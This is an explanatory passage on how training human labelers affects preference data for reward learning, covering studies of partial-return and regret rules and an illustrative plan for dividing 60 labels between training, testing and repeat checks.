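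| What the researchers did | Intended rule | Did choices move toward it? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the rule, with practice and feedback | Partial return | Yes | No, it was worse |
| Taught the rule, with practice and feedback | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | Regret | No | Yes |
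| Asked which path had better immediate outcomes | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Asked which path reflected better decision-making | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

People trained on partial return followed it more closely, but the reward learned from their choices was worse. The researchers attribute this to partial return leaving the reward underdetermined. People who learned the regret rule in one game and then switched to another reported more trouble focusing, so the training may have tired them. In a version with random events, a question designed to encourage a third rule significantly moved people toward regret instead. Developers should therefore test whether a new question has the intended effect.

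These participants had a known goal, the score, so the researchers could check whether training helped them express it, but nobody has such a score for the editor. Training clarifies her intent if it defines the task, such as whether to judge an answer by how it reads or by whether it would solve the customer's problem, but replaces her intent if it determines which answer is better.

Much annotator training teaches someone else's standard. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators labeled a training batch alone, then an expert reviewed their work, focusing on systematic errors. *DEXA* (2020) describes showing non-experts expert-labeled examples while they mark phrases in clinical trial reports, and reports high agreement between non-experts and experts. Both methods make sense when the model should learn the expert's standard. But when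 it should learn the editor's personal standard, a supervisor might mistake that standard for a systematic error. Correcting it would make her labels agree better with the supervisor's but remove the standard the model should learn.

People who reuse a data set often can't tell what kind of training the labelers had. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) found that 63 of 74 papers gave no information about training, though it counted only training that involved feedback or discussion. A developer can keep better records by having the editor label a few pairs before and after training and explain any changes. An explanation like "I had misread the question" suggests that training clarified her intent, while "I see what you want now" suggests that training replaced her intent with the developer's.

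### An illustration with 60 labels

The following plan shows how an editor might divide 60 labels. The numbers are an illustration, and nobody has tested this allocation.

| Part | Labels | Position | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied first pairs | 16 | 1 to 16, shuffled | Training |
| Separating pairs | 20 | 17 to 52, shuffled with the test pairs | Training |
| Held-out test | 16 | 17 to 52, shuffled with the separating pairs | Testing only |
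| Repeats of the first pairs | 8 | 53 to 60 | Checking and correcting early labels |

The editor first reads about 20 varied answers without grading them. The first 16 pairs then cover eight kinds of answer, with two pairs for each. The separating pairs test four suspected features, such as length, links, apologies and formatting, with five pairs for each. If she follows her standard 82% of the time, the majority of her five choices will match it 96% of the time for any one feature, but only 84% of the time for all four.

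Half of the test pairs are ordinary, and half are new separating pairs, two for each feature. A model that is right about all four features should match about 6.6 of the labeler's eight picks on the separating pairs, and one that is wrong about all four should match about 1.4. A model that is wrong about only one feature should match about 5.3, which such a small test can't reliably distinguish from 6.6.

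The eight repeated picks can reveal only a large shift in the editor's standard. Even if her standard stays the same, on average she would change about 2.4 of them by chance, so the result would be very surprising only if she changed six or more. The repeats are more useful for correcting labels, because she can look at each changed pick and decide which label to keep for training.

This plan is better than labeling 60 random pairs when pairs that separate two features are rare. If only one random pair in fifty separates them, there is a 30% chance that 60 random pairs will include none. But if one in ten separates accuracy from length, 60 random pairs will contain about six such pairs, one more than the plan provides.

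The best division also depends on the editor's experience. If she has answered customers for ten years, she could replace some repeats with more separating pairs. If she has never had to decide how apologetic a refusal should sound, she might treat the first 16 pairs as practice and train the model only on later labels.
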